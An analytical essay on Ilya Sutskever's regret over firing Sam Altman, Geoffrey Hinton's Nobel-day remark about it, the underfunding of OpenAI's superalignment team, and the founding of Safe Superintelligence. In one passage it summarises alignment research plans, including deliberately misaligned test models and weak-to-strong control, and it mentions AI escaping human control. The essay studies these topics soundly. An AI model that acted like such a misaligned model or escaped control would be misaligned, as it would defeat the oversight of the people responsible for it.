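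The letter was an odd one for Sutskever to sign. By signing it, he called for the "current board members" to resign, including himself. He endorsed its complaint that the board had produced no evidence, though he had compiled the evidence himself. He also threatened to leave a company that he had promised the same day to reunite. The threat makes sense only as a tactic, since nobody would have to leave if the board gave way.

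### What changed in three days

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, voted to fire him on a Thursday and regretted his part by Monday. A fact that was already true on Thursday can explain the reversal only if he learned it or grasped its importance over the weekend. This weakens some popular explanations more than others.

Doubts about the evidence are a weak explanation for Sutskever's regret. His second thoughts about relying on secondhand knowledge date from his deposition, nearly two years after the firing. No testimony describes him losing confidence in the memo on the weekend of the firing.

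Murati supported Altman's return without retracting her criticisms of him, which she has since repeated under oath. This weakens the best argument on the other side, which is that her change of sides might have made Sutskever doubt his screenshots. Most or all of them came from her, and on Monday morning her name was at the top of a letter demanding Altman's return. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said she had moved quickly because the board's decision could have been catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. Toner gave a less flattering account, testifying that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. On either account, Murati changed sides because of the consequences of the firing.

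### The rushed process

Anger at how the board went about the firing is a better candidate, given Sutskever's later complaints about haste, inexperience and poor legal advice.

Sutskever was criticizing a board he sat on. He had thought about removing Altman for a year, so "rushed" can only apply to the final weeks, when he was the person best placed to slow things down. His vote was necessary, and he could have asked the other three to interview the people named in the memo or to hear Altman's side first.

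He may have come to this view of the process only afterwards, since Eddy had asked him in the deposition to look back on it. One sign that he held it in 2023 is the letter he signed that Monday, which contains a harsher version of the same complaint, that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care". But others had written the letter, and he signed it along with hundreds of colleagues, so he may not have agreed with every line.

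The process was also just as hasty on Thursday as it looked on Monday, but by Monday he had seen the damage. A reasonable guess, given the board's behaviour, is that the poor legal advice included advice to say nothing about the reasons for the firing. If so, he had three days to watch that silence turn the staff against him. He probably meant "the board's actions" to include the process, but that does not explain why he wanted Altman back, because a director can think a dismissal was sloppy and still think it was right.

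### The merger as a motive

The Anthropic proposal could explain Sutskever's regret, because it was new, he hated it, and it came up in the three days between the firing and his statement of regret. At the trial he said more mildly that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company. Firing Altman may have looked different to him once he saw what his fellow directors might do with the company afterward.

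Sutskever had thought Dario Amodei's old demands were unfair, which may have made the prospect of a merger with Anthropic worse for him. A merger on Anthropic's terms would have given Amodei more than he had asked for then. But Sutskever gave no reason for opposing the merger, so any explanation, including this one, is speculation.

By his own account, however, the merger talks were over before Monday, so he cannot have written the post to stop the merger. At most, the episode weakened his trust in the other directors and left him with fewer acceptable ways out. His opposition to the merger is well documented, but the claim that it caused his regret is conjecture.

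### Money

Sutskever said in court that his stake was worth $7 billion in May 2026, and he said it had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025. Neither figure shows what he stood to lose in November 2023, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value.

The only public figure for that month is Heath's $4 billion in vested shares, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. OpenAI was then arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so a $4 billion holding would have been nearly 5% of it. WIRED put the company's value at $850 billion when Sutskever testified in 2026, which makes a $7 billion holding about 0.8%. Dilution by new investors alone would have had to shrink his stake by more than four fifths. He could also have sold shares, but when Molo asked in the deposition whether the amount of his interest had gone up or down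 since he left, he answered "Increased". Molo then asked the same thing about its value, and Sutskever may have confused the two questions. The $4 billion may also be based on a later share price. It is safe to say that he had a great deal of money in OpenAI, probably at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that its collapse would have wiped out most of it.

Molo asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been concerned about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever said. Few people in his position would have answered yes, so his denial is weak evidence.

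His actions that weekend are slightly more informative. A merger with Anthropic was one way to keep the company going without Altman, and perhaps to preserve some of the value of its shares. By his own account, Sutskever was the director most opposed to it. Someone thinking mainly about his shares would have wanted to hear more. Sutskever had also turned down Google's money to help start OpenAI, although that was eight years earlier, and people's attitudes to money can change when there is far more of it.

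If OpenAI fell apart, Sutskever would lose both his fortune and his work, and Altman's return would save both. Either money or concern for the company could therefore explain what he did on Monday. Financial self-interest is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Colleagues and friends

Sutskever was under heavy personal pressure. WIRED reports that Brockman testified the two had been "joined at the hip" before the firing. Brockman had quit on the Friday night. Citing unnamed people, *The Wall Street Journal* reported within days that Brockman's wife, Anna, had gone to Sutskever at the office, cried and pleaded with him to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding a few years before.

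This may well have affected Sutskever. He wrote the post to people he knew, about what "we" had built, and he promised a reunion. But he had been prepared to hurt Brockman, having written a separate memo against him and voted to remove him as chair. If friendship had been decisive, it should have influenced Sutskever before the firing too, unless he had failed to imagine how Brockman would take it. That is quite possible, given how badly he misjudged everyone else's reaction.

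In his reported testimony, Sutskever has not cited friendship or pressure as his reason. People rarely cite such motives, which sound less dignified than wanting to save a company. He was under pressure, but how much it influenced him is unknown. An OpenAI lawyer said in court that Sutskever, Altman and Brockman tried to repair their relationship, but that Sutskever had been estranged from the other two ever since.

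### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Sutskever has consistently said that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. In court, he gave this as his reason for signing the employee letter, according to Fortune (2026). Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he described his call for Altman's return as a "Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate long pass at the end of a game. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said.

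The reports of that testimony conflict. ABC7 News says the "Hail Mary" was the firing, and gives "I didn't want it to be destroyed" as Sutskever's reason for it. In that version, he removed Altman to save OpenAI, and the quotes don't explain his regret. Observer's version is more likely to be right, because Fortune independently connects the fear of destruction with the letter. A Hail Mary is also a last-resort long shot. That fits the situation by Monday, but not how Sutskever saw the firing, since he had waited for a board that would support it and thought the staff would hardly mind.

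This explanation also fits the timing. Sutskever did not expect a collapse on Thursday, but by Monday the executives had threatened to quit, hundreds of employees had threatened to follow, and the company's largest investor had jobs available for them. The explanation is also consistent with his post, in which he denied meaning to harm OpenAI and promised to reunite it, and with his "definitely 'No'" to Toner's suggestion. The post matters most because he wrote it that Monday, before any lawsuit and before he had years to improve his story.

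Sutskever's fear that OpenAI was about to fall apart may have been exaggerated. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would really have moved to Microsoft, and it is easy to threaten to leave when everyone else is doing it. Altman's allies had good reason to exaggerate the danger. Sutskever made it look larger himself by signing the letter, since as chief scientist he was signaling to the remaining directors that they could not rebuild the company around its research. But he believed it was about to fall apart, and that is enough to explain his regret. Murati, who was running the company for most of that weekend, has said she believed it too.

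His concern for the company seems to have been emotional as well as strategic. He told the court, "I felt like I put my life into it," and WIRED's reporters thought he looked dejected about no longer being part of it.

### The vote to bring Altman back

Reuters and CNN report that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman. The deposition confirms that he supported the reinstatement but does not describe a vote. When Molo asked why the directors had agreed to resign and restore Altman, Sutskever asked whether he meant the board's reasons or "why I supported this". He placed the agreement "later in the week". In court, he said he sought Altman's return because the company would otherwise be destroyed, which is the only reason he is known to have given.

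Sutskever's vote counted for much less in deciding whether Altman could return. The removal could not have passed without his vote, but it left only four directors on the board. If the same majority rule applied, any decision needed three votes, so the three independent directors could have kept Altman out without Sutskever, and Altman could return only if at least two of them agreed.

Sutskever could not undo the firing by changing his mind. All he could do on Monday was publish the post and sign the letter. Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

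## What Hinton said on the day of his Nobel Prize, and whether it was accurate

Hinton learned of his Nobel Prize at about one in the morning on 8 October 2024, in a cheap hotel in Palo Alto, California. He recalled in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that his phone was face down with the sound off, and that he noticed the call only because he saw a slit of light when the phone vibrated. He thought it might be a prank until more people with Swedish accents came on the line.

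Soon afterwards Adam Smith, who calls new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, interviewed him. According to the transcript in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024), Smith asked what could be done to allay Hinton's fears about AI. Hinton replied that everybody knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but that he had no such recipe for AI. He said one thing governments could do was force the big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that "companies like OpenAI can't just put safety research on the back burner".

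Smith had not mentioned OpenAI when Hinton chose it as his example in the middle of the night, before the press conference. His later remark about Altman was therefore probably more than a joke he made because he was tired.

### The press conference

The University of Toronto held a virtual press conference later that day. Hinton had slept for two hours and had spoken for just over a minute when he brought up Altman, according to Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*. He had just thanked two mentors, David Rumelhart and Terry Sejnowski, and said that his students were "much cleverer than me" and had gone on to do great things. BetaKit's *'AI godfather' Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) quotes him as then saying, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." Hinton added that he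 had better leave it there.

Hinton did not name the student, but he can only have meant Sutskever. He was listing people who had helped his research succeed and could easily have thanked Sutskever for AlexNet, but he praised something Sutskever had done as a company director instead.

ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reports that, when asked to elaborate, Hinton said OpenAI's original aim was to develop AGI "and ensure that it was safe". He said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which he called unfortunate.

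His other answers suggest that he judged companies' concern for safety largely by how much effort and computing power they put into learning to control AI, a test that outsiders can at least try to apply to OpenAI. He wanted perhaps a third of AI companies' effort to go into safety, rather than something "like one per cent", according to Humber Et Cetera's *University of Toronto prof shares Nobel Prize in physics for AI research* (2024). He also wanted governments to make large companies supply the computing power that safety researchers need.

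Hinton made the remark at a press conference in October, on the day the prize was announced, though people often wrongly attribute it to his Nobel acceptance speech. He gave that speech in Stockholm in December, and BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reports that in it he criticised tech companies in general. The press conference was hurried, so his exact words there deserve less weight than a prepared text would.

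The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) also omits the remark. It quotes Hinton's thanks to his students up to "They've gone on to do great things", the sentence just before the one about Altman, and then moves on to his thanks to two colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The page is a selection of quotations arranged by theme, and a university celebrating a prize had little reason to include an attack on a chief executive.

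### The party at Google and OpenAI's reply

About an hour after making the remark, Hinton was at a party with former colleagues at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. ABC News lists Sutskever among the guests, so the two men had a chance to discuss the remark, but there is no public account of what they said to each other.

OpenAI answered that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that hundreds of millions of people used them safely every week. It was describing the products it already sold, and did not address what Hinton had said about Altman's priorities and systems more capable than people, or mention the firing.

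Neither Altman nor Sutskever seems to have replied in public. Hinton has made no known comment on Sutskever's post expressing regret. He may have thought that Sutskever regretted only the outcome, or that Sutskever's regret was mistaken, or he may not have had the post in mind.

### The same complaint four months earlier

Hinton had already contrasted the two men in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI, in a television interview with the Canadian business channel BNN Bloomberg. The channel's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reports his view that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted OpenAI to spend significant resources on it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not wanted to spend too much. He said, "I think (Altman) would like big profits."

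In that interview, Hinton was talking about Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024. In October he used nearly the same contrast to explain his pride in Altman's firing, which happened six months before Sutskever left. Sutskever could have had different reasons for the two decisions, so evidence about why he left does not show why he voted to remove Altman.

Hinton also compared OpenAI unfavourably with Google, his former employer. He said Google had been "very responsible" because it kept its chatbots private until OpenAI's success forced it into a race, though he acknowledged that Google was protecting its reputation and not doing much safety work at the time. Google therefore does not look especially good by the standard he applied to Altman, which was spending on safety. Hinton could still be right about OpenAI, but he may have judged Google more generously because he had worked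 there.

### Whether his student fired Altman

Hinton's remark and his explanation of it involve three claims: that his student fired Altman, that safety was the reason, and that Altman cared much less about safety than about profits.

The first claim, that Sutskever fired Altman, is true, since he cast one of the four necessary votes and told Altman the news. Saying that he "fired" Altman gives him more credit, or blame, than the other three directors, but he had also written the memo.

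Hinton expressed pride in the firing but did not mention that Altman returned within days, with Sutskever's support. When Hinton spoke, Altman had been back in charge of OpenAI for more than ten months.

### Whether safety was the reason

Hinton was asked why he was proud, and he may have meant that he was glad to see Altman fired because Altman neglected safety, whatever the directors' reasons were. In that case his explanation was an opinion about Altman rather than a claim about the board's motives, and the memo and the testimony about those motives cannot refute it.

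Most listeners probably took Hinton to mean that Sutskever fired Altman over safety. The evidence for that is weak, because the directors acted mainly out of concern about Altman's honesty.

Much of this was already public in October 2024. OpenAI had published the law firm's conclusion that safety concerns did not cause the firing, and Toner had blamed a pattern of deception by Altman. But the law firm's report was unpublished, so a reader could reasonably have doubted OpenAI's summary of it, and one of Toner's complaints was that Altman had given inaccurate information about safety processes. The public evidence therefore gave Hinton some support for linking the firing to safety, but not for describing it simply as Sutskever choosing safety and Altman choosing profit.

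Sutskever's public statements did not support that story either. When he announced his departure on 14 May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). The message is poor evidence of what he really thought, because people are usually polite when they leave a company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised it. But Hinton had no public statement in which Sutskever said the opposite.

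Hinton knew Sutskever well. In a podcast interview in June 2025 he said that the two still had lunch when Sutskever visited Toronto, but that Sutskever "doesn't talk to me about what went on at OpenAI", according to a transcript on The Singju Post. He said he had "no inside information" but thought Sutskever had left over safety, because he knew him to be "genuinely concerned with safety". This is a reasonable inference from Sutskever's character, but it is stronger for his departure than for the firing, because someone who cares a great deal about safety can still remove a chief executive for lying.

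### The superalignment team

The best evidence for Hinton's third claim is the history of OpenAI's superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, four months before the firing.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains why the company thought it needed new methods. Developers were training AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' answers, a method that stops working once a system is so much more capable than its judges that they can't tell good answers from bad ones. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at enormous scale. AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone, and automated tools would search a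 model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. The researchers would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that their tests caught them.

All of this needed a great deal of computing power, or "compute". OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Many people remember the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, but it was smaller. Spread evenly, it was 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, that yearly amount would have been less than 1% of the total by the fourth year.

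Even so, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI set research teams' compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the superalignment team's requests.

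One of them said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In that last case, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024 and had until July 2027 to keep it. So the refusals are better evidence than the missed percentage, because a company that considered this research urgent would presumably have approved some of the extra requests from a team that was using so little.

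The team still produced some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

### How the team ended

Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time until they "reached a breaking point".

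Leike is the most valuable witness on this question because he ran the team and criticised OpenAI under his own name. Heads of research teams often think they deserve more resources, but five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said the compute shortage had worsened after the fight over Altman's removal in November 2023. A sixth said it had existed from the start. Both could be right if the team was short of compute from the start and the shortage later grew.

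OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and gave its members other jobs in the company. It said it had moved them into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them "cloistered", as Holmes puts it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. There is a reasonable argument for this, since researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people building the models. However, they can also lose their protected budget and a leader who argues for it.

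Sources differ slightly on when the team disbanded. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she heard at the end of 2024 that the team was about to close (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Press reports from May 2024 are more reliable on the date because they were written at the time. Campbell may have been thinking of what remained of the group. She also described a gradual move from research to commercial products during her years at OpenAI, which matches Leike's complaint.

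The firing may have harmed the team. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back, and no longer helped direct the team, according to Kahn's sources. They said he had been the only member with enough influence in the company to win arguments over compute. If they are right, some of the neglect that Hinton held against Altman in 2024 resulted from the failed attempt to remove him.

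### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Brockman wrote in a joint reply to Leike that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" and that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that they also rejected criticism that OpenAI was rushing out products. They put more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing than on theories about controlling much more powerful ones later.

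Hinton disagrees with Altman and Brockman about how to make AI safe. Altman and Brockman believed that researchers learn most from existing systems. Hinton also wants experiments, and said in June 2024 that researchers should do many of them while AI is still "slightly less smart than us". But he wanted companies to devote 20% to 30% of their computing power to studying how AI might escape human control, and good testing of current products doesn't meet that demand.

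In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company still stood by its promise. Altman wrote on 1 August 2024 that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reports.

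Altman's version of the promise is broader than the original. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never solely for Sutskever and Leike's group. But it promised the 20% for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Altman's wording would let OpenAI count ordinary product safety towards the total, which makes the promise much easier to keep. Without figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't check whether it was kept.

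### Whether Altman cared more about profits

Under Altman, OpenAI fairly clearly gave low priority to the research Hinton cared about most. OpenAI has denied breaking its promise, but it has not published figures that would contradict the people who did the work. Other departures also support this conclusion. Fortune (2024) reported in August that a string of safety researchers had left, among them OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. People leave companies for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than Leike's account. But Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

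The evidence about Altman personally is less direct. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that it would not get the extra compute, and others including Murati took part in the decisions. The sources do not describe Altman refusing a request. As chief executive, he was responsible for the company's priorities and could have overruled the refusals. But Murati was one of his main critics in 2023, and her involvement suggests that the shortage was not due only to Altman's love of profit. Chips were scarce, and every team wanted more.

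"Profits" may also be the wrong word. Altman had said OpenAI needed a commercial arm "to pay the bills" for its computing. A chief executive who believes safety depends on being at the front of the field could push hard for revenue without caring about profit for its own sake. This defence would be more convincing if more of the compute had reached the people working on long-term safety.

Two weeks before Hinton's remark, Altman announced a "mission alignment" team to promote OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone, which was a small point in his favour at the time. OpenAI later disbanded this team too and transferred its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

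Hinton's third claim was thus a reasonable judgement about how OpenAI was behaving under Altman. It was less secure as a judgement about Altman's mind, because Hinton had little personal basis for one. When the podcast host asked him in 2025 if Altman had a good moral compass, he replied, "I don't know Sam, so I don't want to comment on that."

### What Hinton could have known

By October 2024, almost all the evidence on the superalignment team was public, as were reports that Altman wanted to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Those reports would have strengthened any suspicion that OpenAI was putting commercial interests first. Hinton apparently drew on the reporting about compute, although he remembered it slightly differently in 2025. He said he was "fairly sure" that OpenAI had promised a significant fraction of its compute to safety and then reduced it, whereas Kahn's sources said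 the team never got the promised amount.

Hinton could not have read the memo or heard Sutskever explain his vote or his change of mind, because that evidence became public a year or more later. It would have supported his crediting Sutskever with the firing but weakened the case that safety was the reason.

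## What the regret shows about Sutskever's convictions on safety

Hinton also spoke about his own regrets on the day his Nobel Prize was announced. When someone asked him during a telephone call with the press whether he regretted his role in developing modern AI, he described two kinds of regret. People can feel guilty about something they shouldn't have done, or they can regret something they would do again in similar circumstances although it "may in the end not end well", according to Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024). Hinton felt no guilt and would do the same research again, but he worried that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control.

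He has kept to this distinction since. In Stockholm that December, he again denied feeling guilty but said he wished he had "thought about safety earlier", according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later, Sun (2025) quoted him saying he would do the same again "with the same knowledge I had then", because he had expected AI to be mainly good.

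Guilt, as Hinton uses the word, requires knowing at the time that you are doing wrong. In his Nobel-day answer, Banbury FM quotes him as saying "something you knew you should not have done". This leaves out a common case, in which someone acts in good faith and later learns that their reasons were bad. A director who fires a chief executive for lying, then learns that the executive had told the truth, isn't guilty in Hinton's sense but no longer thinks the firing was justified.

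Hinton's distinction therefore needs a small change to fit Sutskever. Someone who regrets the result of an act wishes it had turned out differently but still thinks the reasons for it were good, while someone who regrets the reason no longer thinks so. Suppose OpenAI's staff had been indifferent to the firing, as Sutskever had expected, and Altman had not returned. Sutskever would have been satisfied if he regretted only the result, but if he regretted the reason, he would still have thought the board had wronged Altman.

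### Which kind of regret Sutskever expressed

Sutskever withdrew none of his accusations in his regret post. He also didn't take back what he had told employees at a company meeting shortly after the firing, that it was "the board doing its duty". The post therefore fits regret over the result better than a change of mind about the accusations, though his silence is weak evidence.

His sworn testimony is more useful. In the deposition he said he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and at the trial he still defended the reason for the firing. If he had come to think that Altman was honest, saying so would have helped OpenAI's defense, and he had a large stake in the company. He did have some reason to stand by his accusations, since he now competes with Altman and would look foolish if he dropped them. Even so, regret over the result is a much more likely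 explanation.

Sutskever's regret is little evidence of his convictions on AI safety, because his main charge against Altman was dishonesty. He could have decided that Altman was honest after all and remained just as frightened of advanced AI, or he could have still thought Altman was a liar while caring mainly about OpenAI's success. Evidence of his convictions on safety has to come from what he did next.

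### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that Sutskever kept his convictions on safety and backed Altman's return because he thought the alternative was more dangerous. The other is that his convictions weren't strong enough, and when he had to choose, he put the company, and perhaps his colleagues or his fortune, ahead of safety.

An act is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose Sutskever had a 60% chance of doing something if his conviction about safety survived and a 50% chance if it gave way. Seeing him do it should make an undecided person only about 55% confident that the conviction survived. If the chances were 60% and 10%, that confidence should be about 86%. Most of what Sutskever did after November 2023 is closer to the first case, because both a worried scientist and an ambitious one could easily have done it.

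Both hypotheses also assume that he had the full conviction to begin with. He clearly believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, since he had set up a team to control it. There is less evidence that, before the firing, he put preventing a catastrophe ahead of speed. He had spent almost eight years helping OpenAI build larger and more capable models, and he may always have thought that the right response to a dangerous technology was to build it himself and do it well. If so, he did not have to compromise his convictions about safety that weekend in order to regret the firing.

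### From the employee letter to the farewell

In the letter Sutskever signed, employees asked for Altman's return and for nothing on safety. One would expect him to sign it if he had lost his conviction. He could also have signed with his conviction intact, but then he might have tried to get something in return. He was the chief scientist and had written the case against Altman, so his change of sides was valuable. He could, for instance, have asked for guaranteed computing power for the superalignment team, but no such request is publicly known. The three independent directors held out for another two days, and Altman came back without his board seat and with an inquiry to follow.

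The letter therefore counts somewhat against him, but not too much, because he thought his life's work was falling apart, and people who are frightened often don't think to bargain.

Sutskever then remained an OpenAI employee for almost six months but hardly appeared at the office. Some people said he was leading the superalignment team remotely, and others that he had lost access to its work. If he had put his love for the company above everything else, he would presumably have wanted to go back to work there. If he had put safety first, he had good reason to fight for the team, which was short of computing power, or to leave quickly and say why. A broken relationship with Altman and Brockman explains his absence better than either motive, and the absence may not even have been his choice.

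In his farewell post of May 2024, Sutskever said he trusted Altman and Brockman, among other leaders, to build safe AGI. He had earlier written a memo about each of them. He added that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him.

Taken literally, Sutskever's farewell is the best evidence that he had lost his conviction, or at least that he no longer thought Altman a danger to the mission. Politeness and OpenAI's harsh exit agreements are reasons to discount it, but not to dismiss it entirely, because Leike left the same week and criticised the company's priorities in public. Sutskever had far more money at stake than most of his colleagues, but he could have thanked everyone without mentioning safety.

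The month after his farewell, Sutskever announced a company whose main selling point was that it would protect safety work from products and commercial pressure. This makes the farewell harder to believe, because he would have had less reason to start the company if he had been confident that OpenAI was handling safety well. The farewell was probably mostly courtesy.

### Founding Safe Superintelligence

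Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SSI as having one goal, one product and one roadmap, and as planning to advance capability and safety together. Sutskever said at the launch that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then.

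Sutskever's decision to start an AI company, Safe Superintelligence, is very weak evidence of his convictions on safety. Investors would have backed almost anything he proposed, and famous researchers who leave one laboratory often start another. The word "safe" in the name is weak evidence too, because it helps the company attract staff who worry about AI and helps investors distinguish it from OpenAI.

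Sutskever's promise to sell nothing is more informative. OpenAI had begun releasing products and needed revenue, and Leike had complained that safety lost out to products. A founder who had stopped caring about safety would have had no obvious reason to give up sales. Of everything Sutskever did in 2024, the promise is the best evidence that his conviction survived.

SSI's policy of not selling products cost Sutskever little, though. The company raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion with no product and no revenue, according to 机器之心, and the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put his own holding at $6.75 billion in July 2026. Investors' money made up for the missing sales. The policy could also serve speed as well as safety, because a company without products can put all its people and chips into reaching superintelligence. In SSI's founding statement, the founders promised to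 advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead, but they did not explain how they would know if safety had fallen behind.

Sutskever also refused to sell SSI when Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever took over his job. The refusal to sell shows that Sutskever wanted to keep control of the research, perhaps because he distrusted Meta with it or because he expected SSI to be worth much more later.

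### What he said under oath

In the deposition, Sutskever said he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" and a new company seemed a better place for it. He said SSI's purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research". When Molo asked what that meant, Sutskever said he had a new idea and wanted to try it.

Sutskever answered all of these open questions without mentioning safety. Hinton had inferred that he left OpenAI over safety, but Sutskever's explanation under oath does not support that inference. This is mild evidence that safety was no longer his main concern. It isn't stronger because he gave short answers all day, thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, and had good reason not to describe his secret research in front of other companies' lawyers. His new idea might also itself be about safety.

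When Eddy questioned him, Sutskever said he expected that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among the candidates would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for anyone who could be called a saint to get the job, and that it was "worth trying".

Sutskever described this as his view "right now", which suggests that he may have thought differently in 2023. If so, his regret might come partly from losing faith in what firing Altman could achieve. A board can remove one manipulative chief executive, but if the job tends to go to people who are good at gaining power, his successor may well be manipulative too. That would be a third kind of regret, in which the charges against Altman were true but removing him would not have solved the problem. Sutskever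 could feel it without changing his mind about how dangerous AI is. When he gave this view, he had been chief executive of a company devoted to superintelligence for about three months, and nobody asked him whether he considered himself one of the politicians.

He also said that he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier. He had promised to reunite the company, but within a year he had stopped talking to the two men he had helped bring back. That fits lasting distrust of Altman, though it would also fit a personal quarrel between people who run rival companies.

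At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever finally talked about safety research, saying that the superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", WIRED reports. This is his clearest sworn statement on the subject. But he was praising his own team, and people whose priorities have changed are usually still proud of their old projects, so he might have said it whether or not his own priorities had changed.

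At the trial, Sutskever also connected the firing with safe AGI, Reuters reported. That is better evidence about the kind of regret he felt than about his convictions on safety, because his complaint was still that Altman was dishonest.

### The case against him

The most damaging argument against Sutskever is that he chose to preserve OpenAI the one time that acting on his safety convictions might have meant losing it. Toner had said that the end of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, but by his own account, Sutskever was sure that in November 2023 it was not. Safety convictions are supposed to matter most when acting on them requires sacrifice. He then started another company to build superintelligence, adding a competitor to a race that people with his worries usually want to slow down.

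His opposition to the Anthropic merger makes this worse. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one, and a merger would have turned two leading competitors into one. Someone who put safety first might have had good reasons to reject it, such as doubting that Anthropic was safer or expecting the staff to leave anyway. But Sutskever, who had at least a defensible answer to Toner, offered no argument against the merger. His explanation was that he "just didn't want to". People talk that way about something that belongs to them, and at the trial he said he had felt "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI".

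His defenders can reply that OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work. Microsoft had jobs waiting for Altman, Brockman and the staff. If most of them had gone, the same researchers would have been building the same technology under Altman, but at an ordinary company with shareholders and no nonprofit board legally bound to the mission. If that forecast was right, even someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe should have wanted Altman back at OpenAI.

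This is a good reply, and the main reason why signing the employee letter doesn't prove that he gave up his conviction. But it depends on the forecast. Some staff would have gone to Google, Anthropic or start-ups, and the rest would have lost months of work in the move, which is a benefit if you think the whole field is going too fast. Saving OpenAI also preserved less than he might have hoped, since the new board was much less likely to remove Altman again.

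Sutskever is also not known to have made this argument himself. He must have known about Microsoft's plan, because the employee letter he signed described it, but he spoke instead of having put his life into OpenAI. Someone with a firm safety conviction could have done what he did for this reason, but his own words suggest that attachment to OpenAI moved him more.

His defenders can make a similar reply about SSI. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others were going to pursue superintelligence whether or not he did, and a company with a better method might show the rest how to do it safely. But OpenAI's founders had said much the same about Google, and Anthropic's had said it about OpenAI. Any new company can make this argument, so making it is not a sign of being careful. Better signs would be publishing safety research, letting outsiders test the models, or naming conditions under which the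 company would stop. After two years SSI had published no research. It may be keeping its work secret because methods that make AI safer could also make it more powerful. That is a respectable reason, but the secrecy means outsiders have to trust the founders.

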